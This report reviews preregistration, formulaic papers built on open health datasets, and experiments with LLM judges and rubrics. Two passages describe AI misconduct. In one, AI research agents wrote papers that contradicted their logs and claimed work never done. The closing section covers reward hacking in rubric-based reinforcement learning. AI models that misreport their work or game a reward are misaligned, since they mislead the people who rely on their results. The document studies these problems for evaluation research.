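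Both comparisons have selection problems. A different team scored the 52 older plans, and those plans date from 2016 or before, since when researchers may have become better at preregistering. However, *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, a separate audit, found no improvement in plans' usability over time, and also found that more comprehensive templates usually went with more usable plans. Authors who sought peer review may already have been more careful. Spitzer and Mueller also declared a conflict of interest over the template.

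They dealt with that conflict by making their own study a registered report. According to PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers*, reviewers in this format assess the question and methods, and accept the study, before the research takes place. A second review follows when the results are in. Acceptance doesn't depend on whether the results are positive, so the authors have less reason to search for significant results.

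The published correspondence shows what a reviewer can add to a template. Spitzer and Mueller planned 24 tests of individual choices and had dropped the correction for multiple testing. Lakens (2024), in *Examining the restrictiveness of the PRP-QUANT Template*, pointed out that some tests would probably come out significant by chance, and Spitzer and Mueller restored the correction. A template could have included a question about whether they had a reason for omitting it, but a reviewer was needed to judge whether the reason was good.

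The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's current form, *PRP-QUANT Template V4*, is long, but it only recommends the minimum set of items it marks with stars, and users can export a plan that leaves them blank.

### Whether the paper follows the plan

A precise plan doesn't restrict researchers who can ignore it without being noticed. Spitzer and colleagues found 19 articles that resulted from the PRP-QUANT plans, and 14 of them (73.68%) contained undisclosed departures from the plan. According to *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, mismatches occur mainly in data collection, statistical models and the rules for excluding data, all of which a researcher could use to change a result.

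Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of preregistration*, proposed a score that covers both halves of the problem. For each of five parts of a study, coders give the plan 0, 1 or 2 points for strictness, then give the paper 1 point if it follows the plan on that part and 0 if it doesn't. The total is

effectiveness = sum of (strictness × consistency)

If the red-pump plan earns full marks on all five parts but the paper follows it on only two, it scores 4 out of 10. A vaguer plan that earns 1 point for each part and is followed throughout scores 5. Multiplying the two numbers gives no credit for precise promises that the author breaks, but a reader who saw only the plans would prefer the red-pump plan.

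A departure from the plan can be justified. If half the pumps turned out to have broken meters, a researcher would be right to switch to interviews. Lakens made this point about the PRP-QUANT study, and the study team agreed that what matters is whether researchers report the change. One of the reviewers added that even a plan with hardly any detail is informative, because it shows the reader that most decisions were still open. To show this, a field left blank because the researcher hasn't decided is more useful than a confident answer the researcher never intended to follow.

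### Results from studies with a plan

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones without preregistration. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others, although preregistered studies should report fewer positive results if preregistration prevents p-hacking. Effect sizes did not differ significantly either. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. They also used power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs) more often, in 55% of cases compared with 23%.

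The near-identical rates of positive results are weak evidence that preregistration failed. The team counted results that matched a planned hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly everything in the results sections of the others, including minor tests that may come out negative more often. The preregistered studies had all won a prize or a badge, so the researchers who ran them may have been unusually conscientious, which could explain the larger samples as well as preregistration could.

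Other comparisons did find a difference. Two that van den Akker and colleagues cite, both of which included some registered reports, found lower rates of positive results in preregistered studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of 515 studies linking brain measures to psychology, 81% of preregistered studies reported at least one significant association, compared with 97% of the rest. Only 26 of the studies mentioned a preregistration, so the 81% is 21 studies.

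The gap is widest for registered reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this difference may reflect which studies people submit in each format, since many early registered reports repeated earlier experiments, often because someone doubted the original finding. The ordinary papers also came from a search for the phrase "test the hypothesis".

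Even so, a 96% success rate is hard to believe in a field where samples are often too small to detect the effects being studied. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce false positives, publication bias (journals' preference for positive results), or both. A registered report commits both the researcher and the journal, whereas an ordinary preregistration leaves the journal free to turn down a disappointing result. This may explain why registered reports appear to have a much larger effect.

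### Plans that a chatbot could write

Bakker and colleagues scored only plans written before ChatGPT was released, so applying their findings to machine-written plans requires some inference. Most of their 29 items check whether a plan includes a particular detail. A chatbot can easily supply an exact rule for handling outliers and add that the researcher will use no other. A current model could probably write a plan that scores higher than the best human-written one in the sample, even for a study that nobody intends to carry out.

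A specific answer in a preregistration, though, creates an obligation that an invented figure in a grant application does not. Suppose a chatbot writes a plan for the red-pump study that specifies 400 households, a significance threshold of 1% and a particular statistical model. The researcher files it unread, recruits 120 households and uses a threshold of 5%. She must admit to the changes or hope that nobody compares the documents. A careless plan takes almost no effort to write but may be difficult to carry out, while a researcher who planned the study properly has less to explain.

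The template's value as a filter depends on somebody comparing the plan with the article, and the 14 articles with undeclared changes suggest that this often doesn't happen before publication. A language model might do this comparison cheaply. Spitzer and Mueller agreed during review to share their full scoring data with other scientists. A researcher could use the data to test whether a model finds the same undeclared changes, and how often it reports changes when an author followed the plan.

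Checking a paper against its preregistered plan may not catch someone who invents data to fit the plan. Machine-written text also makes it easy to file many plans. A person who registered 20 separate studies of effects that don't exist would have a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level, and could publish that study with a genuine, dated plan that it followed exactly. To detect this, an editor would have to search the archive for the other 19 plans.

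### When the data came first

Preregistration is weakest for research on data that anyone can already download. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, medical examinations and laboratory tests, and aims to recruit about 10,000 people in each two-year round. The latest round has more than 700 variables, which free software can extract automatically. If none of 700 variables were really connected to a disease, about 35 would still appear connected at the 5% level, and each of those results would be enough for a paper.

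Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 NHANES papers that linked one factor to one health condition. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Twenty-eight of the papers linked a factor, such as blood cadmium or poor dental health, to depression. Each reported a significant result without correcting for the others. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as a single set of tests and applied a standard correction, only 13 remained significant. They acknowledge that the right number of tests to correct for is debatable. If other factors were tested but never published, even 13 would be too many.

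The choice of years is also suspicious. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten used only some of the available data. One examined the index's link with diabetes in 2003–2018 and another in 2017–2020, although data were available for 1999–2020. The authors may have had good reasons, but without a dated plan a reader can't tell whether they picked the years before or after seeing the results.

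These papers can be specific, and their evidence exists, since anyone can download the same survey and repeat the calculation. They would pass many of the requirements that stop an invented bug report. But they give no sign that the authors chose the question before they knew the answer.

The surge extends beyond one survey. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health datasets and found nine for which publications had risen well above the earlier trend. Researchers published 23,005 papers using these nine datasets in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using one American database of public health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years.

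Both teams suspect AI-assisted work by paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced papers. The timing fits that suspicion, but the teams inferred it from publication patterns and did not test who or what wrote each paper. The papers in excess of the forecast are not necessarily all empty. Some of the 13 surviving links with depression may be real, and a person could have produced the other 15 without AI.

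### Can anyone verify the commitment?

*Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) makes ten recommendations to authors at the journal *PLOS Medicine*, including preregistration. Preregistration would discourage people from running analyses without a question in mind. But an archive's date shows only when a plan was submitted, and an author could run hundreds of tests on open data before registering the best one. A new experiment usually leaves dated records of recruiting and paying participants, which can be compared with the registration date.

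Even registered reports rely on trust when the data already exist. Spitzer and Mueller already had some of their data, and the plans they intended to score were already online. They certified that they had not yet observed any of the data, and the reviewers recorded this as a lower level of protection against bias. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded studies of existing data from their audit because preregistering such studies is a different kind of exercise.

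*Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires five declarations. Authors must list similar papers that each co-author has published in the past three years, explain what is original in their own, list related work by others, say how they corrected for multiple tests, and disclose any use of chatbots. An editor can check the lists of papers against a publication database. The number of tests is much harder to check, and the journal's editors admit that the guidelines work only if authors are honest.

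Other journals have been more drastic. *PLOS* journals automatically reject these studies unless the authors add something, such as an experiment or new analysis that validates the result. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) reported that one journal has banned such papers outright. A similar ban on all 28 depression papers would have kept out the 13 that passed the correction as well as the 15 that failed it. Extra validation is a better test, but it costs money, and Rudan and colleagues point out that open data are especially valuable to researchers in poorer countries who can't afford to collect their own.

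Suchak and colleagues would rather have data providers issue application numbers that every paper must cite, so that an editor could see what the authors had asked to study. The data provider would then hold the record of the commitment. But an application process is not enough by itself. UK Biobank and a large Chinese survey of ageing both require an application for access to individual records, and they are among the nine datasets with unexpected growth.

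For ongoing surveys, testing a plan on the next round of data is a cheaper solution. NHANES released its 2021–2023 results in September 2024, so a researcher who had filed a plan that August could not have tried it on those results first. If a link between cadmium and depression appeared in the old data, the plan would state how to test it in the new round, and anyone could run that test on the day of release. Honest researchers would mainly have to wait, possibly two years or longer, and the next round might not include the variable they need.

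## Controlled comparisons of itemised checks and overall judgment

A template changes what authors write. Testing whether separate questions also help the reader requires an experiment that keeps the documents the same and changes only the method of judging them. Psychologists have compared methods of human judgment for decades, and computer scientists have recently begun to do the same with LLM judges.

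Itemised judgment can differ from overall judgment in three ways: a rubric may tell readers what to look for, make them answer each point separately, or fix how the answers combine into a verdict. Rubrics also vary in how finely they divide the task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which give separate scores for a few broad qualities, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. The AI reviewers that scored soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 were using an analytic rubric, and confident framing still raised the scores they gave.

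### Formulas and interviews

To predict which patients will return within a month, a hospital can have a doctor read each file and form a view, or use a formula that adds up points for age, diagnosis and earlier stays. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour that compared these two methods. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The pattern held regardless of the judges' experience. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview material, possibly because vivid impressions led them to neglect duller facts. A common reading of this research is that people gather information well but combine it poorly.

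Job interviews provide evidence on the effect of structure itself. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same prepared questions and the interviewer rates the answers on fixed scales. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated how well common hiring methods predict job performance. Employers hire only some of the people they assess, which can make a method look less predictive than it is, and earlier summaries had often corrected too heavily for this. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports that ratings from structured interviews correlate with job performance at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. The previous estimates were 0.51 and 0.38, so both fell but the gap between them widened.

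If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, an employer who picks the higher-scoring of two candidates gets the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one. Results also vary a lot between workplaces. In the least favourable tenth, the correlation between structured interview scores and job performance is 0.18 or lower, no higher than the average for unstructured interviews.

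Neither finding transfers directly to machine-written submissions. Researchers can fit a formula to past cases with known outcomes, but a funder rarely learns which rejected projects would have worked. The questions in structured interviews are often better as well as fixed, so the scoring method can't account for all of the benefit. Patients also can't change their age to suit a hospital's formula. Job candidates do prepare answers to please interviewers, but they have to defend them in person, while an applicant who submits a chatbot's text does not.

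### Reports with one planted flaw

Asgari and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with LLM judges. They invented 12 cloud computing accounts, each with an inventory of its settings and two security problems that a good report had to mention. In one account, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and the system kept no log of who had read them. For each account, they wrote two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missed problem, an invented problem, a real problem in the wrong place, or an exaggerated consequence. The judge saw the inventory as well as the report, so it could check every statement.

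The report that missed the logging problem was clear, specific and entirely true. When asked only for an overall verdict, all three judges passed every correct report. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that missed a problem, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 83% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75%.

The table shows Sonnet's results under different instructions. The general scale covered how closely the report followed the inventory, how complete it was, and how easy it was to act on.

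| What the judge received | Correct reports passed | Reports with a missed problem caught |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an overall verdict | 100% | 0% |
| General scale from 1 to 5, with a pass mark of 5 | 56.2% | 100% |
| Six hand-written checks, as a list | 95.8% | 100% |
| The same six checks, as a paragraph | 97.9% | 100% |
| Twelve model-written checks, as a list | 4.2% | 100% |
| The same twelve checks, as a paragraph | 4.2% | 100% |

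Both sets of checks also caught all the other flawed reports. The second row shows the effect of greater severity without a checklist. With a pass mark of 4 on the general scale, Sonnet still passed 58% of the reports with a missed problem. Raising the mark to 5 caught them all but also rejected nearly half the correct reports. The six checks caught the same flaws and rejected about one correct report in 24, so their advantage did not come from severity alone. The choice of judge also mattered less with the six checks. All three models passed at least 95.8% of correct reports with them, but between 12.5% and 79.2% with the general scale and a pass mark of 5.

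Nearly all the improvement came from telling the judge what to look for, and having it answer point by point added almost nothing. The six checks worked equally well when written as a paragraph that asked for a single verdict. The twelve model-written checks did equally badly in both forms because they required details that correct reports had no reason to include, such as a note that none of the storage accounts had a lock against deletion.

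Adding checks did not by itself increase false rejections. The judge caught 52% of flawed reports with two of the hand-written checks, 74% with four, and 100% with all six, while the share of correct reports it passed stayed at 95.8%. With only four of the model-written checks, it rejected nearly 80% of correct reports.

The hand-written checks had a great advantage because their author knew what the inventory contained. To test what happens without that knowledge, Asgari and colleagues later added another real problem to each inventory, such as access keys that nobody had changed for 400 days. The old checks caught none of the 12 reports that omitted the new problem. A different rubric included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory, and it caught all 12. Open questions can cover problems that a rubric's author did not foresee, although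 they look less rigorous than narrow ones.

This experiment was small, with only 24 correct reports in the main test, and every judge was a Claude model. Each flawed report contained one mistake in otherwise sound work, so it was not empty in the way a fabricated grant proposal is. The judge also had access to the truth, which courts and funders seldom have.

### Generic checks on real text

Institutions often want one checklist for every submission. Asgari and colleagues tested generic checks on two existing human-labelled datasets. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations and meetings, some of which misstate what the participants said. RAGTruth contains AI-written answers and news summaries that should rely only on a given source. Claude Opus wrote ten checks for each dataset in order of importance, and Sonnet applied the top three, the top six or all ten.

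| Instructions | SummEdits: sound-pass rate | SummEdits: catch rate | RAGTruth: sound-pass rate | RAGTruth: catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Three checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Six checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| Ten checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, ten checks caught about seven percentage points more of the unfaithful answers than an overall verdict did, but rejected nearly half the faithful answers that the overall verdict had passed. Youden's J, which combines the share of unfaithful answers caught with the share of faithful answers passed, fell from 0.69 to 0.36. On SummEdits it fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Only the three-check version on RAGTruth scored higher than the overall verdict, at 0.70, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Structure alone therefore did not improve the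 judge, and a long generic list made it clearly worse.

One check, which prohibited conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported, accounted for much of the poor result on RAGTruth. Just over half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed it. Suppose one passage says that a museum opens at ten and another says that it is closed on Mondays. A literal judge may reject the answer "You can visit from ten on Tuesday" because it is inferred from the two passages together. The people who labelled RAGTruth had accepted light reasoning of this kind.

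When Sonnet read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful answers. A single doubtful inference no longer caused an otherwise good answer to fail. This result is compatible with the finding that formulas combine evidence better than experts do. A formula for predicting which patients will return to hospital weights each fact according to past outcomes, whereas under an all-must-pass rule, failing any one check is enough to reject an answer, however minor or unreliable that check is.

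### How false rejections multiply

Suppose a rubric has n checks and each wrongly fails a share e of sound submissions. If the mistakes are independent, the share of sound submissions that survive all the checks is

sound-pass rate = (1 − e)ⁿ

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of sound applications, and their errors are independent, about 60% of sound applications (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten. A fund with 200 sound applications would lose about 80 of them, even though each check, tested alone, would pass 95% of them. With twenty such checks, 36% would pass. To keep 90% of sound applications with ten checks, each check could wrongly fail only about 1%.

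Mistakes often overlap, since one unclear sentence may fail several checks at once, and the total loss is then smaller than the formula predicts. But the formula worked well for the security reports. Across 12 versions of the rubrics, Asgari and colleagues multiplied the pass rates of the individual checks for each account and came within two points of the observed sound-pass rate.

Allowing one failed check lets many more sound submissions pass. In the example with ten checks, it would raise the share that pass from 60% to 91%. When the researchers allowed one failure in a model-written security rubric, the share rose from 5.6% to 69.4%, whereas three rounds of rewording had left it at 5.6%.

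That tolerance can let flawed submissions pass even when the checks are well designed, because a good rubric may have only one check for each kind of flaw. For the payroll account, five flawed reports failed the hand-written rubric, four of them on just one check. Those four would have passed if a single failure had been allowed. An institution could let some checks reject a submission by themselves and treat others as minor, but it would need someone to decide which checks belong in each group.

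### Rubrics that drift

Many organisations now ask a language model to write a rubric and then improve it. Asgari and colleagues gave models the hand-written security checks and asked them, in four rounds, to look for ambiguities and gaps. The sound-pass rate fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1% in two runs with Opus, to 5.6% with Haiku, and to 63.9% with Sonnet.

All three correct reports on the payroll account failed each of the three checks that Opus added, although its revisions looked like careful editing. The new checks required a report to recommend a repair, mention missing logs on a second storage account, and mention one of the minor gaps in protection.

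Drift could also make a rubric too lenient. The researchers gave 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail" to Opus, along with its own rubric's verdicts on them. Opus then revised the rubric to make repair advice optional and added the open question about other weaknesses. That one revision raised the share of sound reports that passed from 5.6% to over 80% without losing any catches. When Opus reviewed the improved rubric without labels, it deleted the open question for nearly every account, calling it "vague" in one change note. The catch rate for unforeseen omissions fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Sonnet turned the question into a closed list, and Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into it.

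The model's own test cases did not expose the problem. In every round, the judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on at least 71 of the 72 invented reports, but the rubric still rejected 94% of genuinely correct reports. The model had written the invented good reports to its own standard, so they contained the repair advice that its rubric required.

To see which checks were useful, the researchers used the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. When checks are added to a rubric one by one in random order, the verdict on a report changes to "fail" at the first check the report fails. If the report fails three checks, each is equally likely to come first, so each receives a third of the responsibility. This share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. A check makes a unique catch when it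 is the only one that a flawed report fails, because the report would pass without it.

Across all the revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught an incorrect report that every other check missed, and only two had contributed to the rejection of a correct one.

The proposed remedy treats each rubric revision like a change to computer code. A gate blocks the deletion of any check that catches something the others miss, and blocks new checks that reject a correct report. It also freezes checks that came from a person or from labelled examples. The gate kept nine of ten drifting rubrics within five points of their original quality. In the tenth, a rewritten check entered as a new one and rejected correct reports, so the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75% to 58%. On SummEdits, the gate recovered only about half the loss because some important rules were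 clauses inside longer checks.

The gate also needs labelled examples. A software project can often establish whether an old bug report was right, but a funder has few known false rejections to learn from. Allowing the model only to delete or merge checks was a less demanding protection. It did no harm to the security rubrics and little on RAGTruth, but it lowered the sound-pass rate on SummEdits by about eight points.

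Model-written rubrics can be better when experts guide them. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) generated criteria for judging financial research and compared the resulting scores with scores from rubrics written by human experts. On two of three benchmarks, its scores agreed with the experts' more closely than those of any other method tested. Its criteria also tended to include the value an answer should contain, whereas other methods mostly named the topic. Requiring a report to give the operating margin as 12%, for example, goes beyond checking that a margin is present. *FinAutoRubric* included the expert's expected value in 41% to 81% of criteria, depending on the benchmark, so an expert would still have had to fill in many.

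### Rubrics written before the papers

Experts may write their standards into a rubric, then find that they care about something else when they read a real submission. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Into the Unknown* with scientists connected to American national laboratories. Ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished research projects and stated what a successful paper would have to show. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them and to the instructions. Nine AI agents then attempted every project, and a judge compared each paper with its code and experiment logs.

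None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity checks. In 90 cases the paper did not match its code, in 85 its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 it reported work the agent had not done. The judge could test the papers' claims against the logs, but a reader with only the paper could have missed many of these faults, as the reviewers of CycleResearcher's papers apparently did.

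To validate the rubrics, Lee and colleagues asked people who had written the original studies to read three of the new papers each, without knowing which agent had written them. The researchers split these readers' comments into separate points and checked whether the rubric results contained the same judgments.

| What the experts commented on | Expert points | Covered by the rubrics | Covered, and with the same verdict |
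|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its stated goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubrics reproduced every judgment on the question they were written to answer, but fewer than half of the judgments on quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper told no story, which no rubric item covered. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric had two sensible items on this, but the judge gave the paper good marks because it included comparisons with earlier work, without checking whether they explained the motivation.

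Because no paper met the full standard, this study can't show how often the rubrics would reject a sound one. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the best-performing agent, although the papers the experts read came from other models.

The results depended heavily on the rule for combining answers. Only one of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers included everything it was supposed to deliver, but eight contained at least 90% of it. Repeated judgments also showed that a single item can change a paper's grade. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged the same 52 papers four times, it gave identical answers on 93% to 95% of the items but the same overall grade to only 58% of papers. GPT-6 Astra was less consistent on items, at 88% to 90%, but gave 87% of papers the same grade every time. Its answers seem to have changed more often on papers that had already failed on other items. Lee and colleagues therefore took a majority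 vote of four judgments on each item.

An LLM judge can also agree with an expert on most items yet miss many of the failures. In *BIABench* (2026), AI agents analysed images from biological research, and a cell biologist checked the files they produced. The biologist answered "no" if an agent claimed something but no file supported it. On the 221 most important items, an LLM judge agreed with the biologist 97% of the time. A judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed 96% of the time, because only eight items had failed. The LLM judge caught four of those eight.

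### Separate criticisms and separate answers

Reviewers can also itemise their objections. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to raise individual concerns about whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. They rewarded the model for making correct and important criticisms and for covering the serious problems other reviewers had found, whereas earlier training methods mostly rewarded reviews and scores that resembled those of human reviewers.

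*PaperCritic* scored 45.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its criticisms that were good with the share of known problems it found. The best conventionally trained model of the same size scored 23.7, and Claude Opus 5, a much larger general model, scored 39.1. Opus found 74% of the known problems, compared with 51% for *PaperCritic*, but only 29% of Opus's criticisms were both correct and important, compared with 47% of *PaperCritic*'s. A conference that rejected every paper Opus objected to would reject much sound work.

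These numbers rest largely on another language model's labels. Three human experts rated a sample of the criticisms, and the model's labels correlated with their ratings about as closely as the experts' ratings correlated with one another (0.62 and 0.60). In a small direct test, experts preferred *PaperCritic*'s review to one from a leading general model for five of seven papers. *PaperCritic* does not recommend acceptance or rejection, so its results support judging criticisms one at a time but don't show what share of bad papers it would catch.

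Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, came closer to isolating the effect of separate answers. They asked three LLM judges to rank 16 chatbots by their replies to 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. In one condition, each judge read a checklist as guidance and gave a single score from 1 to 10. In another, each judge answered yes or no to every check.

With single scores, the two judges that disagreed most ranked only seven of the 16 chatbots in the same position. With separate answers, those two agreed on 14. After the researchers removed about a third of the checks, all three judges agreed on every position. Some of the removed checks had the same answer for every chatbot, and others got different answers on repeated runs.

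This suggests that separate answers reduce the influence of a particular judge. But single scores already produced very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.986, and the researchers chose which checks to discard partly by using the judgments they later compared. Each ranking also averages thousands of answers, whereas a grant application has only ten or twenty. Three judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. The study measured how consistently the judges ranked chatbots and did not test whether they could recognise empty text.

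### Judges that ignore the criterion

A checklist works only if the judge's verdicts depend on the checks. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by reversing the checks. For example, a criterion might require a medical answer to state a starting dose, and its reverse might require the answer not to state one. The judge's verdict on the same answer should change when the criterion is reversed.

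The judge usually kept its verdict, changing it in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. In a second test, the criterion stayed the same and the judge saw one answer written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and an even older small model wrote the reversed criteria and the contrasting answers. The researchers checked this material, but some pairs may still not have been true opposites, in which case an unchanged verdict could have been right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did respond to the checks in the security experiment. It passed every report with a missed problem when it had no checks, and caught all of those reports when it had the right checks. So only some LLM judges ignore their criteria. But an institution that uses a small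 model to save money could receive a completed checklist in which every answer reflects the same overall impression.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this isn't necessarily a fault. For example, someone who knows that a driving test includes parallel parking can expect more people to fail without watching anyone drive.

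### Human reviewers of machine-written work

Most of the recent experiments used LLM judges, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) asked human experts to review two papers that AI agents had written on the same topics as the experts' own research. The experts gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. One thought that the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results, and the other objected that it had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts. Few funders or journals can find experts who have done similar work to review every submission in such depth. The study also had no comparison group of reviewers who used a checklist.

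None of these experiments randomly assigned human reviewers to use either a checklist or their overall judgment on the same machine-written texts, some sound and some empty. If reviewers caught 60% of the empty texts using overall judgment and 75% using a checklist, about 150 independent verdicts on empty texts in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The trial would also need sound texts, so that the catch rates could be compared when both groups pass the same share of them. A third group could read the checks as a paragraph and give a single verdict, which would show whether people benefit from answering each question separately, as the Claude judges in the security experiment did not.

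## Experiments in which text is optimised against a rubric

Few of the texts in those comparisons came from writers who had practised on the rubric, whereas real applicants do practise. They study published criteria, copy winning applications and drop wording that failed, so a form that screens well at first may screen badly a few years later. Training a language model on rubric scores speeds this up. The model writes many thousands of answers, and each score makes it more or less likely to write that way again. Researchers can also compare the model's rising score with judgments not used in training, which funders can seldom do for their applicants.

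### Nonsense essays with top marks

In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates wrote BABEL in four weeks. The program turns one to three keywords into a nonsense essay. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes sentences such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The essays were submitted to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The site used the Educational Testing Service's (ETS) automatic marker, e-rater, which also supplied one of the two scores on essays in the real exam.

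Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the score and length of each of the 38 essays that E-rater scored. All received at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. The four essays that scored 4 were the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, while 14 of the 16 that scored 6 had more than 950. The automatic comments included praise for a "clear and insightful position".

E-rater measured features that usually accompany good writing, such as long and rare words and the number and length of paragraphs. ETS weighted these features so that the total came close to human scores on ordinary essays. Perelman compares this with judging how well read people are by the books on their walls, which usually works but can mislead if an interior decorator bought the books by the foot.

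ETS responded with a classifier that separates nonsensical computer-generated essays from good-faith ones, described in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023). Perelman objected that students couldn't run BABEL in an exam room but could easily memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs. ETS researchers had already found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did. One possible reason they gave was that coaching schools there taught students to memorise long passages.

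### How a model trains on a rubric

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs earn. In mathematics, a program can often work out the reward by checking the answer. For questions without a single right answer, developers now often use a rubric, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, review the many versions of this method. A typical one repeats four steps:

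1. The model writes several answers to a question, often 16, without seeing the rubric.
2. An LLM judge decides whether each answer meets each check in the rubric for that question.
3. A formula turns those verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The training program compares the rewards and adjusts the model so that answers like the better ones become more likely.

The formula is usually a weighted share:

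reward = total weight of the checks met / total weight of all checks

Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer then earns the weight of each fault it avoids.

Suppose the invented water fund gives 3 points for stating the number of wells, 3 for the cost, 2 for naming who takes the samples and 2 for saying what happens after a bad result. An application that states only the number of wells and the cost earns 6 out of 10, or 0.6, even if both figures are false. If the model's other attempts average 0.4, training makes that kind of application more common.

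Optimising text against a rubric risks reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure doesn't. This can happen because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out.

### Credit for checks that the answer did not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In some runs the rewards came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and in others from a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

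A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but did not influence the training. In a separate test, its members agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the checks that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

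exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel members rejected / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
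| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the model's apparent improvement late in training was therefore not real. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

The rates cover only new credits, so they don't mean that the judge was wrong about 65% of all checks. A judge that makes occasional random mistakes will produce some false new credits even if the model hasn't changed. As the model runs out of real improvements, these mistakes make up a growing share of new credits.

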